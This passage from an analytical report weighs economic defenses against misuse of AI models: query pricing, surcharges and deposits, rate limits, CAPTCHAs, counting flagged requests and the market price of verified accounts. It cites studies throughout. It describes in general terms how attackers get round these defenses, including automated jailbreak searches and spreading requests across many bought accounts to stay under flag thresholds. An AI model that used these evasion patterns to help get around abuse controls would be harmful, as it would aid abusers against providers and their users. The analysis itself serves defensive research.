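Neither model can separate cause from correlation. A registrar that wants high-volume customers may offer low prices, discounts and an API together. ICANN also notes that the researchers knew which features each registrar offered, but not which ones phishers had used. The API figure is based on only 31 registrars, which allows few independent comparisons, and one registrar's .top domains made up an eighth of the malicious sample. In the first model, free security certificates are also associated with 81% fewer malicious domains. Phishers have no obvious reason to avoid a free certificate, so that estimate probably reflects something else about the registrars, and the price estimates might too.

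The data are also getting old. *ICANN 86*, a 2026 commentary by EuroDNS, a registrar with a stake in the outcome, objects that ICANN's work on abuse policy still relies on this 2024 study.

An actual price change is more informative. Nosyk and colleagues cite research on China's .cn registry, which raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and tightened its paperwork requirements at the same time. Spammers moved to other domain endings, but either change could have driven them off, and the total amount of spam may not have fallen. They also cite a comparison in which endings that gave domains away had 331 times as many phishing domains as those that charged. Charging anything at all may therefore matter more than raising an existing price by a dollar.

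Measurements of how small fees affect social platforms and app stores are harder to find. X now charges for each item an automated program reads and each action it takes. Until April 2026, its self-service options were flat plans at $200 and $5,000, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026). Under the new system, spammers pay in proportion to the size of a large campaign, but they no longer have to pay $200 to start a small one. Comparing spam before and after the change would show which effect was larger.

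### Token prices and their decline

xAI's *Pricing*, from October 2026, lists Grok 4.7 at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. A request with 1,000 tokens each way costs 0.8 cents, about a sixth of the price on Claude Fable 5.2. Heavy users also get discounts. Input that the system has recently processed costs $0.50 per million tokens instead of $2, which favors anyone who sends the same long prompt again and again. Some older Grok models are 20% cheaper for customers who can wait up to a day for the answers.

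These prices are already too high for the crudest high-volume misuse. Storm's pharmacy spam earned $8 per million messages, while writing a million short messages costs about $170 even on GPT-6 Luna. A spammer could not afford to have a model write each message, but could have it write one and send that to everyone. A charge per query therefore affects only misuse that needs a new answer for each target, such as personalized phishing or a conversation with a victim.

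This protection is weakening as AI prices fall. The research group Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching an older model's benchmark score fell. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell 40-fold per year. Across all the benchmarks and scores, the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The data end in early 2025, and Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline, about five- to tenfold per year for a given level of performance.

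*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found an even slower decline, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. Du tracked market tiers, whose models also improve over time, so these figures understate how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper. An abuser needs only a fixed capability, because a model that writes a convincing phishing message today will still be good enough next year.

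Cheaper hardware explains only part of the decline. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Most of the rest of the decline probably comes from smaller models that match older large ones, more efficient software and competition among sellers. If the price of GPT-6 Luna's abilities falls fivefold per year, the cost of writing a million messages will drop below Storm's $8 in about two years, or in about 16 months if the price falls tenfold per year. To keep the charge constant, a provider would have to stop passing its savings on to customers while its competitors continued to do so.

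Free allowances can bring the price to zero before then. In 2025, xAI offered teams $150 a month in API credits in exchange for sharing their requests with the company, according to Apidog's *Free Credits*, a third-party copy of the documentation. At Grok 4.7's current prices, $150 would pay for about 68,000 messages with 200 tokens of input and 300 of output. An abuser who can open ten such accounts gets ten allowances, so the cost depends on how hard it is to open an account. The abuser would also have to share every request with xAI. X gives new API customers $20 in credits, but only after they save a payment card and make a first purchase, which makes repeated claims harder.

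### How high a flat price would have to be

Recent measurements of what AI-written phishing earns are scarce, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose one recipient in 10,000 loses $500 to the phisher. Each message then earns five cents on average, and writing it on Grok 4.7 costs 0.22 cents. The provider would have to raise its price about 23-fold before the campaign lost money. An honest company that uses the model to draft 10,000 customer replies of the same length each month would then pay $500 instead of $22.

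Searching for software flaws presents the same difficulty with larger sums. If a flaw sells for $10,000 and takes $500 worth of tokens to find, the price would have to rise 20-fold to deter the seller. Security teams that run the same search to fix their own software would also pay 20 times as much. In both examples, the honest customer's requests look much like the abuser's and may be worth less per request, so no flat price deters only the abuser. Laurie and Clayton had the same problem with email, although honest senders at least sent far fewer messages than spammers.

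### Deposits and surcharges

A provider that can detect some abuse can do better, for example by requiring a deposit. Customers get the deposit back when they leave in good standing and lose it if the provider bans them for abuse. Forfeited deposits add to what an abuser pays to replace banned accounts. If the provider bans abusive accounts after 500 requests, a $25 deposit adds five cents to each request. An honest customer loses only the interest, about $1.25 a year at 5%, and takes a small risk of a mistaken ban.

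The other option is a surcharge on requests that the safeguards flag. Suppose the provider flags 0.1% of honest requests and 50% of abusive ones. Abusers then pay the surcharge 500 times as often per request. If the provider also blocks flagged requests, an abuser has to try again to get an answer. With a normal price of c per answered request, a surcharge of s and a flagged share of f, the average cost of an answer is

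c + s·f / (1 − f).

At f = 50% this is c + s, because the abuser pays an average of one surcharge per answer. At f = 0.1% the surcharge adds about a thousandth of s.

The following table applies all three designs to a request that normally costs 0.8 cents, as on Grok 4.7. The flat charge and the surcharge are each five cents, and the deposit is $25.

| Design | Abuser, per answer | Honest customer with 10,000 requests a year | Honest customer with 100 requests a year |
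|---|---|---|---|
| Flat charge | 5.8¢ | 5.8¢ | 5.8¢ |
| Deposit | 5.8¢ | 0.8¢ | 2.1¢ |
| Surcharge | 5.8¢ | 0.8¢ | 0.8¢ |

With any of the three, the phishing campaign that earns five cents per message would lose money. The deposit and the surcharge cost most honest customers little, but unlike a flat charge, they depend on the provider detecting abuse. If an abuser has a jailbreak that the provider flags only 1% of the time, the surcharge adds just 0.05 cents per answer. The deposit also adds only 0.05 cents if an account lasts for 50,000 requests instead of 500.

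The surcharge is therefore better suited to raising the cost of finding a jailbreak than the cost of using it later. If the provider had flagged half of the 660,000 queries in the automated attack that AISI reported, and charged five cents for each, the surcharges would have added $16,500 to a bill of about $330. That much might matter even to someone planning low-volume misuse, provided they have to do the search themselves and pay with their own money, rather than use a stolen API key and leave the bill to its owner.

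xAI already has a surcharge of this kind. It charges $0.05 for each request through its main API that it identifies as a violation of its usage guidelines before generating an answer. When it finds a violation later, it still charges for the tokens generated. The rate card does not give flag rates or a reason for the fee, which may be intended to recover costs as much as to deter. The 0.1% and 50% used here are illustrative.

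Forfeitable deposits for AI access appear to be only a proposal so far. X requires prepaid credit for its API, which also makes the customer pay first, but an abuser who has used most of the credit before being banned has little left to lose. Email had a closer equivalent in IronPort's Bonded Sender service, where bulk mailers put up money that they could lose through complaints. Laurie and Clayton mentioned it as a possible way to accommodate mailing lists.

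In 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues also proposed a computational puzzle for AI, designed to increase the computation needed to copy a model by collecting its answers. The puzzle became harder as a user's queries revealed more about the model, so ordinary users had little extra work. A puzzle adds little protection to an API that already charges for use, and an attacker can solve it on hijacked machines without paying for the computation, as with email puzzles.

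### The burden on honest users

Even if the filters are accurate, surcharges fall mostly on honest customers when abuse is rare. If one request in 10,000 is abusive, honest customers pay about 95% of all surcharges at the flag rates above. Each of them pays very little on average, but the provider earns money from its own false alarms and so has less reason to fix them. It could avoid this by refunding mistaken charges or giving the proceeds away. An attacker who sees the surcharge immediately also learns which wordings the filters catch. Adding it to the monthly bill would hide this, except where the provider also blocks the request.

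False alarms are also concentrated among certain customers. A biologist or security researcher may trigger the filters in 5% of requests instead of 0.1%. A surcharge of five cents per flagged request would then raise their average cost per answer on Grok 4.7 from 0.8 to about 1.06 cents, an increase of a third. Someone who tests safeguards for a living would pay far more. Sending 100,000 harmful requests, half of them flagged, would add $2,500 in surcharges. Developers who build a chatbot on someone else's model may have to pay whenever one of their users types something forbidden. This gives them a reason to screen requests, but it also lets a hostile user run up their bill.

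Flat charges and deposits are hardest on people with little money. In the table, the deposit more than doubles the cost per request for someone who makes only 100 requests a year, and a student in a poor country may not be able to pay $25 up front. Requiring computation instead of money doesn't solve this, because a puzzle that takes ten seconds on a fast PC could take an hour or more on a handheld device, as Laurie and Clayton noted. X made small projects affordable again by moving from $200 plans to payment per use.

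A provider could waive the surcharge for safety researchers and lower the deposit for students, but abusers would then pose as researchers or students. It could instead refund deposits quickly to accounts with a clean record, or waive the first few surcharges for every account. Neither requires knowing who the customer is, but an abuser can exploit both by opening many accounts and behaving well on each for a while. How much extra abuse these exemptions allow again depends on the price of a new account.

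## Limiting request rates and adding challenges

A provider can enforce a rate limit without judging whether any request is harmful. An attacker with many accounts can get around the limit, so providers also add challenges, such as a code sent to a phone or a picture puzzle, to make it harder for a program to open and run accounts in bulk.

### What a limit counts

Providers have to decide what to count, whose use to add together, what period to cover, and what to do when a customer reaches the limit. A cap on requests alone favors long ones, and OpenAI advises customers who reach such a cap to combine several tasks in each request. A cap on tokens removes that advantage. A per-minute cap prevents bursts but permits a large daily total, since 60 requests a minute come to 86,400 a day. A daily cap restricts the total but lets a program use the whole allowance in the first minute.

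The main providers combine several limits. The table draws on Anthropic's *Rate limits*, OpenAI's *Safety checks* and the developer documentation of OpenAI and Google, all from the second half of 2026.

| Service | What it counts | Whose use | Window | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Requests, input tokens, output tokens | Organization | One minute, refilled continuously | Error, then a wait |
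| Claude API | Spending | Organization | Calendar month | Pause until next month |
| OpenAI API | Requests, tokens | Organization and project | One minute or one day | Error, then a wait |
| OpenAI API | High-risk requests | Organization or end user | Usually seven days | Delay, warning or block |
| Gemini API | Spending | Project | Rolling ten minutes | Error, then a wait |

Limits also depend on a customer's history. Anthropic may start new organizations on a lower "Evaluation" tier, partly to prevent fraud and abuse, and raises their limits automatically as they build up a record. Google bases its higher Gemini tiers on how much the linked billing account has spent on its cloud services. An attacker who wants a high limit therefore has to spend money first or buy an account with a history.

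Even the entry-level limits are generous, because they have to suit businesses. Anthropic's Start tier allows 4,000 requests and 100,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 combined, and $500 of spending a month. At that rate, one account could make 10,000 attempts with 1,000 tokens each way in an hour and 40 minutes, if nobody noticed what they contained. At the prices of the newer Claude Fable 5.2, they would cost $480. The automated attack that AISI reported cost about $330, so a $500 cap would not have stopped it either.

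### Time, accounts and deadlines

With a stricter limit of 100 requests a day, the same 10,000 attempts would take 100 days on one account or one day on 100 accounts. Getting around the limit this way would cost the attacker $10 if accounts cost ten cents each and $3,000 if they cost $30 each.

More generally, an attacker who wants N requests within T days, under a limit of r requests per account per day, needs at least

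N / (r·T)

accounts. Bans set a separate minimum. If an account lasts for L requests before the provider bans it, the attacker needs N/L accounts however long the work takes. The larger of the two numbers determines the bill.

Suppose the provider bans abusive accounts after 500 requests. The 10,000 attempts then use up 20 accounts even without a rate limit. With the limit, an attacker who must finish in one day needs 100 accounts, which increases the account bill fivefold. An attacker who can wait five days still needs only 20, so the limit adds nothing to the bill. A rate limit therefore raises the attacker's costs only when the deadline is short enough that r·T, the number of requests each account can make in that time, is smaller than L, the number that triggers a ban.

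Providers can impose deadlines on attackers by patching jailbreaks quickly. If the jailbreak in this example stopped working after a day, the patient attacker would have to buy 100 accounts too. Slower attempts also give human reviewers more time to read flagged conversations, which would lower L.

### Challenges for suspicious logins

The best measurements of how extra checks affect attackers come from login pages. When a login looks suspicious, Google asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) examined how these challenges performed against real hijackers in 2018. They collected 300,000 challenges shown to bots, 50,867 shown to phishers, and 453 shown to attackers who had singled out one of 214 known victims. The table gives the share of challenges that the attackers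 failed.

| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a prompt on the owner's device | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Enter a code sent to the owner's phone | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Enter a code sent to the backup email address | 100% | 92% | – |
| Enter a code sent to any phone | 100% | 45% | – |
| Name the recovery email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
| Name the last login location | 100% | 10% | – |

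Some of these figures rest on few cases. The 79% figure has a margin of error of 26 percentage points, and the 100% figure for login location has a margin of 28 points. Across all bot logins in one month, Google stopped more than 99.99% of hijacking attempts. It chose the strongest challenge the real owner should have been able to pass, and a hijacker who failed it could not switch to a weaker one.

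The challenges worked best against the cheapest attacks because those attacks earn the least per account. For example, bots try leaked passwords on millions of accounts. If a hijacked account is worth $1 to the bots' operator and getting past the challenge costs $2, the operator loses money on every success. An attacker who wants one particular person's email may value it at thousands of dollars and spend days tricking that person into giving up a code. Targeted attackers who succeeded went through as many as nine challenges, and some who failed gave up only after twelve.

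The perfect scores against bots probably overstate how well challenges would work for AI accounts. Doerfler and colleagues caution that some bots may only have been checking whether passwords were valid, without trying to pass the challenge. They also identified the bots with Google's own detection system, which would have missed the best-disguised ones. An operator with a reason to invest in passing the challenge might do much better.

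Most of these challenges would not stop someone who jailbreaks a model from their own account. A prompt on the owner's phone confirms that the owner is logging in, and a person who opened an account to misuse it is the owner. The challenge most like an AI sign-up check is the code sent to any phone, because it requires only control of a working number. No bot in the sample passed it, but phishers passed it 55% of the time. A phone check at sign-up would therefore probably hold back crude bots that open accounts in bulk, but do little against people willing to obtain phone numbers.

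### Honest users who fail

The challenges also turned away many real owners. Only 47.8% of challenged logins from unfamiliar devices or networks succeeded in the same session, compared with 89.5% of ordinary password logins from familiar ones. Within a week, 97.3% of the challenged users had signed in, slightly more than the 95.8% of those who needed only a password. The remaining 2.7% were not necessarily locked out, because some people rarely log in, and some of the failed attempts were probably by hijackers.

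Google gave a reason for these failures in a blog post quoted in *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?* (2019). In one experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when challenged, and another 34% could not recall their secondary email address. People who had chosen two-factor authentication, and so expected to need a device, succeeded in the same session 88.2% of the time.

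Most people who want to read old email can tolerate a week's delay, but a company whose product depends on an AI model would lose a week of business. Checks at sign-up or before a limit increase do less damage than checks that interrupt a running service, because the customer does not yet depend on the service or the higher limit.

### Attacks spread over many addresses

Attackers respond to limits by spreading out their requests, as login records show. In *Araña*, Islam, Bohuk and colleagues (2023) studied more than 34 million login requests at two American universities. An earlier analysis of the same data looked for internet addresses that flooded the login page and found three attacks. The new analysis found 29 clusters of malicious logins, in which attackers had guessed the passwords of 1,157 users.

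In one cluster, 843 addresses sent 10,535 requests within 23 hours. Each sent about 12, too few for a per-address limit to catch, and together they guessed the passwords of 258 accounts. Another attacker used a single address but sent only one request a minute, on 15 days spread over two months, and guessed 501 passwords. Both universities temporarily locked an account after too many failed logins, but none of the attacks triggered the lock, and most tried only one or two passwords per user.

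Islam and colleagues found these attacks by grouping all the requests an address had sent in a day and describing each group by features such as its failure rate, its pace and the share of its passwords that had appeared in known leaks. They removed groups that looked legitimate, used an algorithm to cluster the rest by similarity and checked the clusters by hand. But the method discarded one group of 16,035 malicious requests because too many of them had succeeded for the group to look like guessing. It also ran after the fact, and attackers who knew about it could vary their behavior.

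Many of the attacks at one university went through an old email login system that had no second-factor check and practically no rate limit. For an AI provider, the equivalent would be an older model or a partner's service with weaker limits than the main API. The low price of internet addresses also matters. Spreading 10,000 AI requests over 843 accounts, as thinly as in the first cluster, would cost $84 at ten cents per account and about $25,000 at $30 per account.

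Another defense reduces the attacker's success rate without limiting requests. Credential stuffing works only because people reuse passwords. Thomas, Pullman and colleagues (2019) built a browser extension that warned users when they logged in with a username and password from a known leak (*Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting*). Nearly 670,000 people installed it, and 1.5% of their 21 million logins used leaked credentials. After 26% of the warnings, the user changed the password, usually to one at least as strong.

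If warnings reached everyone on an attacker's list and 26% of the working passwords changed, the attacker would need only about 35% more attempts per success. The increase would be smaller in practice, because real lists include many people who never see a warning. Patching a known jailbreak has a similar effect on people who copied it, but the provider does not have to wait for users to act.

### The price of a CAPTCHA

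A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for programs. Attackers have long paid people to solve CAPTCHAs. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) argued that the defense should be judged by comparing the price of a solution with what the attacker gains from it. At the time, solving services charged as little as $1 per thousand puzzles. The security company F5 later had someone work for such a service, and its *How Cybercriminals Bypass CAPTCHA* reports that the job paid about $0.0004 per puzzle, or $1.92 for an eight-hour day.

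Programs have also become able to solve one type of puzzle after another. According to *Aura-CAPTCHA* (2025), general-purpose software could read 13 popular kinds of distorted text by 2014, and ordinary speech recognition now defeats audio puzzles. Puzzles that need several steps on a web page stayed difficult for programs longer. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3% of the test puzzles and every AI agent did far worse. The most expensive agent cost $94.60 to test and solved 5%.

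Less than a year later, *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reported success rates of 56.8% for GPT-5.4 and 59.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, two general models that newer ones have since overtaken. Training an open-weight model on CAPTCHA puzzles raised its success rate from 39.3% to 84.2%. An imperfect solver is enough for an attacker, since a program that succeeds 57% of the time needs fewer than two tries per solution on average, and most sites allow retries because people fail too.

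Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, combined a small image classifier with an open-weight model on their own hardware and identified 85.4% of test images correctly. This score is per image, and a puzzle contains several images, though they consider their test harder than real puzzles. Their system learned from the puzzles it processed, and it recovered each time when they simulated a site that altered its images every month to confuse the classifier. They also list a cost of $2.40 per hundred solutions for an earlier solver built on GPT-4o. Human labor at $1 per thousand was 24 times cheaper, but a model that runs on the attacker's own computer has no charge per puzzle.

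At $1 per thousand solved, a CAPTCHA at sign-up adds a tenth of a cent to the price of an account. A puzzle before every request would matter more for high-volume misuse, adding $1,000 to the $170 cost of writing a million phishing messages on GPT-6 Luna. But each puzzle would cost an honest user more than it costs the abuser. If it takes ten seconds and a person's time is worth $20 an hour, the honest user loses more than five cents, compared with the abuser's tenth of a cent. API customers could not solve puzzles by hand, because their requests come from programs.

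AI agents that browse the web make this harder for other sites too, because many honest people now send an agent to fill in a form or make a purchase, and a puzzle that stopped all software would stop those agents as well. In the conclusion quoted in *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), Motoyama and colleagues already considered CAPTCHAs a source of low-cost friction that reduces how often a site needs heavier defenses. A sign-up page could still use a CAPTCHA to keep the crudest bots from triggering text messages that the provider pays for.

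### Counting flagged requests

For AI providers, limits on flagged requests are more promising than limits on all requests. A single request often gives only weak evidence of abuse, but a count of flags over many requests can be nearly conclusive. Suppose that a filter flags only 5% of an abuser's requests, and so misses 95% of the abuse, and that it flags 0.1% of an ordinary customer's requests. If the provider suspends an account at the tenth flag, the abuser will be suspended after about 200 requests on average. An ordinary customer would average one flag in 1,000 requests, and the chance of getting ten in that many requests is about one in nine million if the flags are independent.

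Counting flagged queries per account can hinder some automated attacks, because they need very many queries that a filter would flag. If the provider had flagged half of the 660,000 queries in the attack that AISI reported and suspended each account at its tenth flag, the attacker would have needed 33,000 accounts. At ten cents per account, this would have added $3,300 to the cost of a $330 attack, and at $30 per account, $990,000. An attack that succeeds within 20 calls, like the one He and colleagues built, produces far fewer flags, as does someone who already has a jailbreak that the filters do not recognize.

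OpenAI responds to repeated flags in stages. It may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks, and send nothing if the checks fail. When an organization repeatedly makes high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organization loses access to the model. The delay gives an honest developer time to find the customer responsible, but a program sending 100 requests a minute would make about a million in that time. Against such a program, the errors and extra checks during the week matter more than the ban.

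An intermediate response would be to lower an account's rate limit after a few flags. If three flags cut the limit from 1,000 requests a day to 50, an abuser with half of their requests flagged would be slowed after about six requests, and an ordinary customer with 0.1% flagged after about 3,000. The flags would have to expire, or every long-standing customer would end up on the lower limit.

### Linking accounts

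An attacker can stay below the threshold by spreading requests across accounts. If the abuser in the earlier example divides 1,000 requests among 100 accounts, each account makes ten requests and collects half a flag on average, so none is likely to reach ten flags. Together the accounts collect about 50 flags, while 1,000 requests from ordinary customers would collect one. The provider can detect this higher rate only if it knows that the accounts belong to the same attacker.

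A shared payment card, device or sign-up time can link accounts, and so can similar requests. For example, someone using one of FAR.AI's template jailbreaks at scale would send much the same text from every account. A provider could cluster accounts by these features, much as Islam and colleagues clustered addresses. The attacker can vary the wording and pay with different cards, but both take extra effort or money.

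Pooling by internet address alone is risky. A university whose members make 100,000 requests a day from one network would collect about 100 flags a day at the ordinary rate, so a fixed threshold on the number of flags would block the whole campus. Using the share of requests flagged avoids that, but an abuser who sent 1,000 requests from the campus would raise the share only from 0.10% to about 0.15%, which would be easy to miss.

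Attackers can also divide their work among companies. Wang and Reiter (2020), in *Detecting stuffing of a user's credentials at her own accounts*, proposed a way for websites to detect credential stuffing together without revealing passwords to each other. AI providers would find this harder because a jailbreak usually needs rewording for each model, so they couldn't rely on exact matches as websites do with stolen passwords.

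### False alarms and heavy users

Counting flags works badly for people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. A security researcher whose requests trigger the filter 5% of the time reaches the tenth flag after about 200 requests, just like the abuser above. No threshold separates the two, so the provider needs other evidence about the customer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* acknowledges that the company may flag legitimate security research while it calibrates these systems. The company offers appeals and a reviewed program for authorized work, Trusted Access for Cyber.

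Some false alarms have nothing to do with the content of a request. In *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer showed that GPT-5 had returned an error to a request containing only the word "Hello". Another participant advised against retrying, saying that repeated errors could lead to an automatic ban. Whether or not that was true, an honest customer who believes it has no safe way to find out what went wrong.

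A mistake can also affect many people at once. OpenAI may suspend a whole organization for suspicious cybersecurity activity unless the developer labels requests with a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user. OpenAI can then block only the user responsible, although it cannot currently reverse the block. Because developers assign the codes, a dishonest developer could keep inventing new users. OpenAI therefore still counts repeated violations against the organization and tells developers to keep blocked users from opening new accounts.

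OpenAI may reject requests from heavy legitimate users, even those within their quota, if their traffic grows too quickly. It advises customers who reach a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Anthropic has similar "acceleration limits". These rules protect the providers' computers from overload, and a successful product launch is more likely to trigger them than a jailbreak search. The 10,000 attempts described earlier would use only 100,000 input tokens a minute.

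### Signs that a limit is failing

When attackers divide their work among accounts, many of those accounts will sit just below the request limit. If a provider allows 100 requests a day, the number of honest accounts should fall gradually as usage approaches 100, so an unusual number of accounts making 95 to 99 requests deserves attention. Some honest users also throttle their programs to stay within published limits, so the provider should check whether the accounts near the limit are new, share payment details or have a high rate of flags.

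A drop in flags per account can also be misleading. Suppose a provider lowers its limit from 1,000 requests a day to 100, and afterwards ten times as many accounts each produce a tenth of the flags. Each account looks better, but total abuse has not changed. The attacker now uses ten accounts in place of each original one, which costs an extra 90 cents per original account if accounts are ten cents each, or $270 if they are $30 each.

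## Making accounts costly to replace

When a provider bans an attacker's account, the attacker keeps the jailbreak, the scripts and the money. The attacker loses only the money and time needed to get another usable account, and the time can be the larger loss. Opening 500 accounts by hand, at two minutes each, takes almost 17 hours. At $20 an hour, that comes to $333, while 500 ready-made accounts at ten cents each cost $50. People who need accounts in bulk therefore tend to buy them, and the sellers' prices show how much protection a sign-up check provides.

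### From email addresses to established accounts

Without checking identity documents, a provider can ask a new customer for a working email address, a phone number or a payment card, or withhold full access until the account has some history. The table shows what the first three cost an attacker. Its figures come from *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues), a presentation of Google's 2014 research on bought accounts; *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025); and *SoK* (2023), a paper on verifying that online accounts belong to real and distinct people.

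| Proof | Price to an attacker | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0.5–0.8¢ | 2014 |
| Phone-verified Google account | 8.5–50¢ | 2013–14 |
| Code sent to a phone, average by country | 8¢ (Russia) to $4.93 (Japan) | 2024–25 |
| Fake payment card | $25–300 | 2023 |

An email check adds less than a cent to the cost of replacing an account, so it mainly confirms that the provider can reach the customer. A phone check adds ten to a hundred times as much, which is still cents in most countries. Only the payment card brings the replacement cost near the $30 used in earlier examples. *SoK* describes its cost estimates as rough. If the provider accepts five accounts per card, an attacker can also spread the cost of a $25 card across them, which adds $5 to each.

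Account age requirements work differently, because they mostly make the attacker wait. *Broken Gates* (2026) tested AI agents against websites' defenses against bots. One of its methods needed a signed-in Google account. A new account was cheap but did not work, while an established one worked and could be reused for every later attempt. The researchers concluded that requiring an established account makes an attack harder to prepare but is not automatically a strong barrier.

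An attacker can reuse an account until the provider bans it, and a seller who ages accounts before selling them loses some to bans. In the Google research, 68% of the first accounts bought were disabled within a month. At that rate, a seller would have to open about 313 accounts to have 100 left after a month. Aging would then roughly triple the cost of each remaining account, not counting any charge for the wait.

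### Ten months of Google account prices

For the Google study *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas and colleagues followed the market for ten months. They identified 14 sellers, tracked their advertised prices and bought 4,695 phone-verified accounts in two batches. They also examined 300,000 such accounts that Google had disabled for abuse, and used the accounts they had bought to check that this sample was representative.

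The first batch, 2,217 accounts from seven sellers, arrived within a day or two, and every account worked. The accounts cost $85 to $500 per thousand. The sellers had little trouble with Google's other checks. Of the CAPTCHAs shown during the abusive registrations, 96% were solved, which suggests human labor, and the sellers kept the number of accounts per IP address below 20.

Requiring a phone number was meant to make accounts expensive to create, but free internet phone services undermined this by handing out numbers that need no SIM card. Sellers found a way to get 25 verified accounts from one solved CAPTCHA, which cost 0.07 cents. Accounts made this way were 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January. Over the same period, the market price of accounts fell by 30–40%, although accounts that had cost more than $150 per thousand kept their price.

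In January 2014, Google blocked the phone numbers that sellers were getting free by solving a CAPTCHA. It also limited all other known internet phone numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies, to one account each. The price of accounts returned to its earlier level. The researchers report this as a correlation, but a causal link is plausible because the price fell when the free numbers came into use and rose when Google penalized them.

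Sellers found new sources of phone numbers within three months. When the team bought a second batch of 2,478 accounts in April, only 12% used numbers from the carrier Bandwidth.com, down from 80% before, but some used internet phone services that the researchers had not seen earlier. This was the last purchase, so the study doesn't show how long the higher price lasted.

The price change was small in absolute terms. Reversing a 30–40% fall requires a 43–67% increase. At $85 per thousand, 500 accounts cost an attacker about $43, and the increase would raise that to between $61 and $71. A spammer who needs a million accounts would notice the same percentage increase, but it would hardly affect someone spending $400 on a jailbreak search.

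Google later tightened its rules further. In 2019, Xie, Wang and colleagues reported in *Exploring the Insecurity of Google Account Registration Protocol via Model Checking* that Google refused numbers from both internet phone services they tried. It let a mobile number verify at most two accounts a day and ten in total. Sellers were then asking up to $4.50 for a phone-verified account, and those with American numbers cost eight times as much as the others. But Google still accepted numbers from public websites that show incoming text messages to anyone for free.

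Those websites have grown since. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that messages linked to creating fake accounts with these disposable numbers had risen from thousands a year in 2018 to millions. Google, Facebook, banks and governments were sending verification codes to the numbers.

### One number, several accounts

A phone check costs an attacker less than it appears to when one number can verify several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, worked out by how much. If a resource costs K and supports m accounts, and each account also costs c for things it cannot share, such as a CAPTCHA, the cost per account falls from K + c to

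K/m + c.

In 2014, a verification code cost 14 cents and worked for one account. A SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents and could support at least five accounts. The CAPTCHA and email address together added 0.57 cents per account. An attacker who bought codes would therefore pay 14.6 cents per account, while one who used each SIM card for five accounts would pay 3.4 to 9 cents. Estimating the attack's cost from the price of codes would have overstated it by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The cheapest Google accounts sold for 8.5 cents, a price sellers could afford only by reusing phone numbers or finding a cheaper method.

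Raising the price of verification may therefore burden honest users instead of attackers. In the model, the honest user buys one code and the attacker buys SIM cards at 42 cents each, so adding a cent to the price of a code raises only the honest user's costs. Limiting each number to three accounts removes the attacker's savings at no cost to a person with one account, although Maleki and colleagues note that it inconveniences people who legitimately keep several accounts on one number. If SIM cards cost 14 cents, the limit would have to be one account per number.

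### The Cambridge index

More recent prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) introduced. It tracks the daily price of a text-message verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The researchers found 17 sellers and selected the ten with the most web traffic. They calculate the index from four of these at a time and keep the others in reserve. They also record how many verifications each seller has in stock.

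In the year to July 2025, verifying an account cost an average of $0.26 with an American number, $0.10 with a British one and $0.08 with a Russian one, compared with $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. Dek and colleagues attribute the higher prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification to buy one. A comparison between countries can't separate the two causes, and the researchers suggest using the index to test new policies as governments adopt them.

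Prices differ between platforms too. Verifications for Meta, Grindr and Shopify averaged $0.08 worldwide, those for X and Instagram $0.10, and those for Amazon $0.12. WhatsApp and Telegram were much more expensive, at $1.02 and $0.89. On both apps, other users can see which country a number comes from, so a buyer who wants to pass as a local has to pay for a local number. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram.

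The university's announcement names social networks, shops, dating apps and ride-hailing services, but no AI service, so any price for a verified ChatGPT or Claude account is an inference from the others. One SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. According to Dek, sellers recover the card's cost from the most popular apps, then profit from the many smaller ones. Unless demand for AI accounts is unusually high, verifying one by phone probably costs cents too.

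Failed attempts can raise the price of a working verification above the listed price. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and more than 90% with another. At $0.26 per attempt with no refunds, a working verification would cost $1.24 from the first and $0.29 from the second. The difference in success rates came largely from virtual numbers, which many platforms now recognize and block, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

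The high Japanese price protects a provider only if attackers have to use Japanese numbers. If the provider accepts numbers from every country, an attacker can use one from the cheapest. The provider could demand further proof from customers with cheap numbers, but nearly all honest people in those countries would then face the extra check. In the 2014 data, 97–99% of registrations through most of the heavily abused carriers were legitimate, so blocking one of these carriers would have turned away dozens of honest customers for each abuser.

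Laws that restrict sellers also change which phone numbers they offer. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025, but those based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries.

### Taking down an account seller

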